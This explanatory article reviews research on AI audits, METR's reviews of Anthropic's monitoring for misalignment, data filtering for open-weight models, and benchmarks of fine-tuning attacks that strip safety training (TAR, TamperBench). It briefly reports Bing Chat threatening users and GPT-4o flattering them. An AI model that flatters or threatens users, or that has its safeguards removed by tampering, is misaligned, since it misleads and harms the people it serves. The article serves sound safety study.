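The technical safeguard is an interface through which auditors run white-box tests while the weights stay on the developer's servers. According to the paper, this permits every test that full white-box access does. In one version, auditors design tests on a mock model and submit them to run on the real one. Withholding the weights isn't enough to make the interface secure, because an auditor might reconstruct them from other values, such as the products of weights and activations. But sharing a small subset of the weights would probably do little harm. The paper therefore suggests a process for settling disputes over particular requests, and describes designing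 a secure and flexible interface as an unsolved problem.

The physical safeguard is a secure room at the developer's offices. On-site inspection has a precedent in the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends more than 300 inspectors to nuclear facilities. Casper and colleagues draw on financial auditing for legal safeguards, since contracts bind financial auditors to confidentiality and US law limits their conflicts of interest. They argue that such rules could make AI auditors no riskier than employees, whom rival companies regularly try to hire.

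In theory, these measures address the worry about leaks fairly well. They don't address a developer's other reason to refuse, which is that a thorough audit may find something embarrassing or create legal liability. Casper and colleagues concluded that developers would keep limiting access unless the law required more.

### Auditors inside a company

By 2026 some developers had voluntarily gone further. In February and March of that year, METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, ran a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the assessment, which covered the risk of misalignment in AI agents that the companies used internally.

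In October METR published a lighter assessment of Anthropic alone. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it, but did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. However, the internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Reading one fuller document changed their view without any tests on the model, which is good evidence for the value of outside-the-box access.

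METR had much more evidence for its next assessment. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. In the resulting *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

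Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative about the speed of AI progress. METR had secured the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its own findings depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore know that important evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of it.

How far they should trust it is in dispute. In September Anthropic's Amodei committed the company to giving embedded evaluators such as METR "ongoing, employee-like access", and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. SE Gyges replied in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR has too few staff and too little independence, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies,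 and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. METR's disagreement about the warning threshold shows that it will contradict its host. But unlike a bank, which can't dismiss its supervisor, Anthropic could end the arrangement, and the disagreement doesn't show what METR could do then.

The European Commission now has some of the power that METR lacks. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or to check compliance when the developer's documents are insufficient. It can appoint independent experts and request access through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". That wording goes well beyond black-box access but doesn't mention weights or fine-tuning, so the Commission may have to argue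 that they count as appropriate means.

### Tools for governing AI

A legal right to inspect a model is of little use without a safe and effective way to do it. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) catalogs gaps of this kind. It defines technical AI governance as technical analysis and tools that help govern AI by showing where action is needed, predicting whether a measure would work, or making rules enforceable. Anka Reuel and Ben Bucknall led the paper's large team, and Casper was a contributing author.

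The catalog is a grid. One side lists four targets: data, computing power, models and algorithms, and deployment. The other lists six things that people governing AI need to be able to do:

- assess a target
- get access to it
- verify claims about it
- secure it
- turn broad goals into workable rules
- monitor the wider ecosystem

The category of access to models includes the problem of building an interface for white-box audits. The interface has to be flexible enough for auditors, secure enough for developers, and compatible with models of different designs. A regulator can order developers to provide access, but building the interface remains an engineering problem.

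### How much evidence should come before regulation?

Audits produce evidence, and in 2024 many people wanted more of it before governments acted on AI. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of large models, he wrote that regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Casper, as first author, replied with Krueger and Hadfield-Menell in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that regulators who wait for strong evidence may never get it.

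Companies hold much of the relevant information and choose what to release. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in February 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem without publicly explaining its cause. Researchers can easily see when a model insults a group of people, but it is harder to measure whether the model subtly associates the group with worse things. A record of safe operation is also weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

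The paper draws historical parallels with industries that benefited from delay. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress not to act on tobacco without reasonably positive evidence. In 1990 Fred Singer wrote that the science of global warming was too uncertain to justify drastic action. Casper and colleagues printed both statements, unlabeled, beside a 2024 letter from members of Congress opposing SB 1047, and asked readers to guess which was which.

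The comparison shows that a demand for evidence can serve as a delaying tactic. It can't show that the demand is wrong about AI, because it includes only cases in which the danger turned out to be real. People have made the same demand about dangers that never appeared.

The argument is stronger where it distinguishes substantive regulation from process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with AI, much as a ban on an ingredient limits what food makers may sell. Process regulation governs how they go about it, as a rule requiring nutrition labels does. The paper accepts that scientific uncertainty can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but argues against postponing process rules, because they cost less and can reduce that uncertainty.

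They list 15 process measures. Governments would set up institutes to study AI, and developers would have to:

- register their most advanced systems
- assess the risks themselves and have an independent party do so too
- report on security, computing power, shutdown procedures and monitoring after release
- report serious incidents

Other measures would protect whistleblowers, label AI-generated content, and let courts compare a developer's documents with those of its peers. The last addresses a perverse incentive, since lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down dangers because the documents could be used against them in court. If every company had to keep such records, none could protect itself by leaving dangers undocumented, and a careless company would compare poorly with a careful one.

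By the paper's count, nine of the 15 measures were fully in place in the EU as of February 2025, and one each in the UK and the US. None of the seven jurisdictions in the paper fully required independent risk assessments, and none let courts compare documents.

Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued the opposing case in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024). They wrote that policymakers should pursue "highly committal policy" only for risks that meet a high evidentiary standard. A government that commits heavily to a mistaken view of a risk can burden useful work and still miss the real danger. They wanted researchers to establish how much AI adds to existing risk, and to map the possible policies and the conditions that would call for each. In a 2025 version in *Science*, they argued that evidence should inform policy and that policy should help produce evidence faster.

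The two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Both favor registries, testing, incident reports and monitoring, and both want a higher standard of evidence for heavier rules. Casper and colleagues mainly object that the 2024 article gave regulators no particular role in producing the evidence and set milestones too vague for anyone to tell when researchers had met them. They also pointed out that five of its 17 authors had industry affiliations that the article didn't disclose. Readers deserved to know about those affiliations, but they don't refute the article's argument. Casper and colleagues thank two of the 17, Bommasani and Dawn Song, for discussions.

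The main disagreement is over measures that seem light but are burdensome in practice. Registering a model takes some paperwork, but a white-box audit requires skilled people, secure facilities and time. Casper and colleagues respond that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already publicly committed to the most burdensome practices on the list. This is a good response for those three companies, but it also supports exempting smaller developers.

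### Two records of AI agents

Casper also helped build a public record of what developers disclose about AI agents, which are systems that can plan and carry out tasks with limited human involvement, for example by operating a web browser. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) documented 67 agents. Casper and Noam Kolt contributed equally to it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covered 30. Leon Staufer led that project, and Casper and Kolt were its senior authors.

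| | First index | Second index |
|---|---|---|
| Date of snapshot | December 31, 2024 | December 31, 2025 |
| Systems | 67, including academic and specialized ones | 30 widely used, general-purpose products |
| Fields for each system | 33 | 45 |
| Developers who replied | 36% | 23% |
| Safety policies | 13 systems had a public one | 15 referred to a safety framework |
| Internal safety tests | 5 disclosed them | 25 disclosed no results |
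| Outside safety tests | 6 disclosed them | 23 had no public information |

Both teams worked from public documents and asked developers for corrections. The first team found developers much more open about what their agents could do than about safety. Of the 67 systems, 47 had public documentation and 33 had public code. In the second team's data, 135 of the 240 safety entries were blank. Only four agents had safety documentation written for the agent itself, rather than for the model inside it. That matters because an agent's risks depend partly on the tools and permissions its developer adds.

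The two sets of figures don't form a trend. The second team used much stricter criteria, dropped the academic projects and recorded different information, so a percentage may have changed only because the team counted different systems.

Staufer and colleagues wrote "None found" when they found no public information and "None" only when they could confirm an absence, so "None found" doesn't prove that a safeguard is missing. HubSpot, which sells software for building business agents, had reported a security test of its product but not the method or results. Only one of five Chinese agents had a published safety framework, and the researchers note that the developers of the others may have had safety practices they didn't publish.

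A full entry does not prove that an agent is safe, since neither team tested the agents. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was the only one with information in all eight safety fields, and it was also among the eight agents with known incidents or reported security concerns. Casper and colleagues declined to score developers partly because they worried that companies would fill in such a record selectively to look good.

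### Safety without a finish line

In March 2025, Casper argued in a post titled *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge* that safety is continuing work for institutions and that no technical solution will ever finish it. Many researchers instead treat safety mainly as a problem of technical alignment, or getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. Casper's other work helps explain his position, since developers can undo a safeguard or withhold a report, and a model that does exactly what its owner wants can still harm everyone else.

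The best reply is that institutions usually learn from failures, and some failures may not give them the chance. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that researchers must align a dangerously capable system on the first critical try, because nobody would be able to correct a serious mistake. If he is right, better reporting rules can't make up for the lack of a working alignment method.

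METR's October review found weaknesses that Anthropic's public report didn't show, which is the kind of outside scrutiny Casper wants from institutions. But the reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they agreed that the risk was low mostly because of what the models couldn't yet do. That reassurance will weaken as models improve, and auditors will need technical methods for determining whether a highly capable model is safe.

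## Safeguards for open-weight models, 2025–2026

In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) use two OpenAI models to explain why open-weight models need their own safeguards. When an update made GPT-4o flatter its users, OpenAI withdrew it within days. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month in 2025.

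Companies usually put filters on closed-weight models to check prompts and replies, and they can ban customers who misuse the models. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can switch the filters off, and the developer can't see what they do with it. Users can also fine-tune the model until it stops refusing requests, then share the result. People have done this with thousands of text models. Modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

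Open weights also have benefits. Outside researchers can study an open model's internals without asking for access, as they did with the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. Businesses can adapt open models to their needs, and control over the technology is less concentrated in a few companies. Casper and colleagues favor a mix of open and closed models. They warn that some models could enable serious misuse if developers released the weights, and that others could concentrate a great deal of power if developers kept them closed.

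The paper put open models 6 to 12 months behind closed ones. The UK AI Security Institute has since measured a smaller gap in cybersecurity, the newsletter Import AI (2026) reported in July. Two recent open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, whereas the gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The gap also depends on the subject. A joint British and American assessment, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was well below the newest closed models at cybersecurity. Yet K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a general index in October, according to Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. Because the gaps are this short, when a dangerous ability first appears in a closed model, open-weight developers have perhaps half a year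 to work out how to withhold it from their own.

### Models that never learned

Casper suggested in 2023 that developers keep dangerous material out of pretraining data. *Deep Ignorance* tested this by training language models from scratch on filtered text. Casper shared first authorship equally with Kyle O'Brien of EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group. O'Brien led the filtering and pretraining, and Casper led the attacks on the finished models.

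The researchers wanted to prevent models from learning the hazardous biology in WMDP, the multiple-choice test from earlier unlearning research. Their filter had two stages.

1. A language model drew up a list of key terms, such as "pathogen", from 24,453 documents on the subject. Training documents with fewer than two of these terms passed without further checks. About 92% did.
2. A small classifier, trained partly on examples that experts had labeled, read the flagged documents and estimated how likely each was to contain the unwanted material. The team removed those that scored above a threshold.

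Because looking up words takes little computation, filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used in training. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. The last 50 billion tokens made up a final stage with more instructional and specialist text. The strong filter skipped the classifier and removed everything the word list flagged, which was 8.42% of documents in the main stage and 9.36% in the final one. The weak filter did the same in the main stage but used the classifier in the final stage, where it removed 4.96% of documents.

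Filtering caused no measurable loss of unrelated knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, so the researchers had to revise the test before using it to measure hazardous knowledge. They removed questions whose answers models could guess and added a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. On that version, the filtered models scored about the same as random guessing.

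Then the team fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of hazardous-biology text for about 10,000 steps. The filtered models got better at the subject but stayed well below the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking, the best of the older defenses, failed after much less fine-tuning, with or without latent adversarial training.

Fine-tuning on harmless text had undone earlier unlearning methods, and fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking too. The same training left the filtered models' scores unchanged, which is good evidence that they had never learned the material.

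Filtering was a weaker safeguard when the prompt supplied the relevant facts. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract, but models with circuit breaking did not, so the two defenses complement each other. When the team both fine-tuned the models and supplied the abstracts, every defense failed, including filtering combined with circuit breaking.

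The researchers also tried teaching the models falsehoods. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the hazardous documents with incorrect information and mixed the results into the final stage of training. This did not convincingly improve on filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that even false biology familiarized the models with the subject and helped them guess.

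### The price of 10,000 steps

The fine-tuning attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 GPUs, or about 34 GPU-hours. Cloud companies rent these chips by the hour at varying prices. The attack would cost about $136 at $4 per GPU-hour, or about $340 at $10. It used less than 0.1% as many tokens as the original training.

"Resistance" therefore means that the attack fell short at roughly that price. O'Brien, Casper and their co-authors acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands more. A larger model would cost more to fine-tune, but the most worrying attackers could probably afford it.

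They expect an attacker to have more trouble finding good data. Building WMDP's datasets and questions cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material should be harder to collect. However, one person who collected it could share it, or the fine-tuned model, with everyone else. In *Open Technical Problems*, Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether the need for data is a meaningful obstacle.

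### Conflicting results, and second thoughts

Anthropic also tried filtering pretraining data and reached the same broad conclusion as *Deep Ignorance* using different methods. However, Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI found one form of filtering ineffective for gpt-oss. They suspect that the details of the method matter, but companies often don't publish how much data they removed, so outsiders can't tell which ones matter.

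The effect of filtering also depends on the kind of harm. Two other teams filtered out toxic or otherwise harmful text, and their models sometimes became easier to attack. O'Brien and Casper's explanation is that developers can remove precise scientific facts because they come from a small share of documents, whereas a model needs no special knowledge to be abusive or to attempt a harmful request. Hacking poses a different problem because attackers and defenders need many of the same skills.

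In autumn 2026 O'Brien wrote that the paper had been too optimistic. He thought it had concentrated on what filtering could do when it should have stressed that filtering is not enough for a model that attackers can fine-tune or supply with documents. A footnote had played down the risk from supplied documents on the grounds that a person who can find them can also read them. O'Brien now considered this shortsighted. AI agents had made him far more productive even though he already knew how to program, so he reasoned that a capable model could also help someone who already had the dangerous documents. He feared that companies would treat filtering as a robust solution and urged them to invest in tamper resistance.

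One reader, who had seen open-weight developers say little about filtering, asked which companies O'Brien meant. Another thought the worry was misplaced because companies that advertise filtering tend to release weak models under the name of a strong one. O'Brien gave Kimi K3.1 Pro as an example, and the reader predicted that the weights Moonshot released would be less impressive than the model it was demonstrating. An objection raised when the paper first appeared may be harder to answer. A sufficiently capable model might work out the missing facts from general science, which developers can't filter out without making the model much less useful.

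The Kimi case supports O'Brien's concern. Moonshot removed cyber-related data from K3.1 Pro's training text and reinforcement learning, according to *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, against 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. Its failure rate was twice as high, but it still did better than its predecessor. Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid releasing weights that would advance the frontier of hacking ability.

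The result is weak evidence about filtering from the start of pretraining, which *Deep Ignorance* tested. *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a Korean summary of the announcement, explains that Moonshot did no new pretraining. It built on Kimi K3 and removed cyber data only from later training stages, so anything K3 had learned about hacking probably remained.

### Sixteen open problems

Filtering is the first of five kinds of safeguard in *Open Technical Problems*. Casper and colleagues left out measures that anyone with the weights can switch off, and listed 16 unsolved problems.

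| Safeguard | Open problems |
|---|---|
| Choosing training data | Which harms filtering prevents; how to filter many languages, media and larger datasets; when dangerous abilities arise from harmless data |
| Tamper-resistant training | Unlearning that lasts; changing a model's beliefs without side effects; stopping models from using harmful information they retrieve |
| Tampering tests | Common benchmarks; which modifications represent the worst case; which attacks and defenses are worth testing; how to test thousands of models |
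| Staged release | Whether users can reconstruct layers that the developer withholds; making such split models fast and cheap enough; whether special hardware or encryption is practical |
| Tracing models | Watermarks that survive modification; working out which model descends from which; proving how a developer trained a model |

Staged release would let a developer watch how people use a model before giving up control of it. For example, users might run some layers on their own machines while the developer keeps the rest on a server. The last category can't stop misuse directly, but it would help investigators find out where a harmful model came from.

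The paper also reviewed developers' documentation for the most popular model family from each of ten organizations. These had the most downloads, as of October 2025, among organizations that had released general-purpose language models that year. Six mentioned choosing training data for safety, some in three sentences or fewer, and some of these passages concerned later training rather than pretraining. Only OpenAI reported a tampering test, for gpt-oss. None of the ten mentioned tamper-resistant training, staged release or tracing.

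Casper and colleagues caution that developers may use safeguards they don't mention. They also see little incentive for companies to develop safeguards, since a company pays for protection that a determined user can eventually defeat. Still, a developer can easily report a tampering test, and leaving it out of the documentation deprives users of the most relevant evidence about an open model's safety.

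### Defenders' claims and outside tests

Researchers who propose a defense often report that it withstands fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. Casper and colleagues found that when other teams attack the same defenses, the best ones withstand only several hundred fine-tuning steps.

TAR is a good example. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, trained a model against simulated attacks. In each round, they fine-tune a copy of the model as an attacker would, measure how well the safeguard survived, and adjust the original weights $\theta$ so that the attack will work less well next time:

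$$\min_{\theta}\ \lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big]+\lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

The first term is small when the safeguard still works after the attack, and the second is small when the model keeps its ordinary abilities. The two $\lambda$ values set the balance between them. An earlier method tried to maximize the attacker's training loss, but models learned to raise it for only the first few steps, after which it fell. To restrict access to hazardous knowledge, TAR instead trains the attacked model to be maximally uncertain about its next word. This eventually worked throughout the simulated attack.

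After attacks, the TAR model averaged 31.3% on hazardous biology, not far above chance, while the RMU model scored 57.7%. The TAR model's score on other subjects had fallen from 67.3% to 54.9%. In the 2024 abstract, Tamirisa and colleagues wrote that attackers could not remove the safeguards "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning". When they published the paper at a conference in 2025, they changed "thousands" to "hundreds" in the abstract. They also changed their description of tamper resistance from a tractable problem to one on which progress was possible.

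Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), with Casper as a contributing author, built *TamperBench*, a common test of how well safeguards resist tampering. They attacked 21 open-weight models in nine ways and searched for the most damaging settings for each combination of model and attack. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general ability, because a model too damaged to be useful is not much of a threat. A separate scorer rated replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how fully and convincingly the model complied.

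For every model, at least one attack pushed this score above 0.74. Five of the models were versions of Llama 3 with published defenses, including circuit breaking and Casper's latent adversarial training. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but even before any attack, the TAR model scored about 0.18 on general ability, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. Hossain and colleagues then themselves applied seven defenses to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks without a serious loss of ability. In limited tests, models with 32 and 70 billion weights were about as vulnerable.

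Defenses helped against a weaker attacker. The team limited one attack to 64 steps and only 2% harmful data, then tuned the defenses to resist it. One defense, Booster, cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. This might protect against a business accidentally weakening a model's safeguards while adapting it, but not against someone trying to remove them.

*TamperBench* tested defenses that make models refuse, so it neither confirms nor refutes the claims for filtering. The 10,000-step figure in *Deep Ignorance* still comes from the team that proposed the defense. Casper had broken many defenses before, so he had good reason to attack the models hard, but the paper warns that other attacks could probably extract more.

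### Do company choices shape misuse?

In *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025), equal first authors Max Kamachee and Casper and their colleagues argue that even a safeguard experts can remove may deter people with less skill or patience from making nonconsensual sexual images and videos. They also argue that a company foreseeably contributes to this abuse if it trains a realistic video generator without effectively filtering out sexual content, adds no adequate safeguard afterwards, and releases the weights. Websites that host models designed for such abuse amplify the harm.

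The researchers compared ten families of open-weight video generators, using the overall amount of sexual content as a proxy for abuse. Alibaba's Wan 2.x accounted for 40% of the search results on sexual Reddit forums and 16% on others. On CivitAI, a site for sharing models and their output, it accounted for 94% of the sexual videos and 91% of the others, so its lead there mostly reflects its general popularity.

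Their best evidence comes from Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Stability AI trained the first version on poorly filtered web images, then filtered out adult content for version 2.0. On CivitAI, searches for three sexual terms returned more than 179,000 images from the 1.x models and 128 from the 2.x models.

However, far fewer people used the second version for any purpose. CivitAI had 0.49 sexual fine-tuned models for every non-sexual one based on 1.x, and 0.20 for 2.x. Those figures imply that 1.x also had about 80 times as many non-sexual models as 2.x. Adjusted for popularity, 1.x had about two and a half times as many sexual models.

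That adjustment may be too strict, because filtering could itself have made version 2.0 unpopular. Some users said people had abandoned it for this reason, but users also complained that it was poor at depicting celebrities and imitating artists, which could have driven people away too. Alibaba also reported filtering Wan's training data, without explaining how, but people still use Wan for sexual content.

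The comparison is reasonable evidence that filtering changes which model people choose, but weaker evidence that it reduces abuse, since anyone who disliked version 2.0 could keep using the first version. Kamachee and colleagues reply that inconvenience still matters, especially because many perpetrators are teenagers. They cite piracy research in which removing links to pirated content from search results raised legal sales by 11–14%. This makes their argument plausible, but unlike people looking for free films, someone who wants to humiliate a classmate has no legal substitute.

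Companies' choices also matter for closed models. xAI deliberately let its Grok video generator produce sexual content, and in late December 2025 people used Grok's image editor to make up to 7,751 sexualized images an hour. A company can tighten the rules on a closed model afterwards, but users can keep copies of open-weight models. When CivitAI banned models made to depict real people in May 2025, users saved more than 5,000 of them and reuploaded them to Hugging Face, another model-sharing site, which was slow to remove them.
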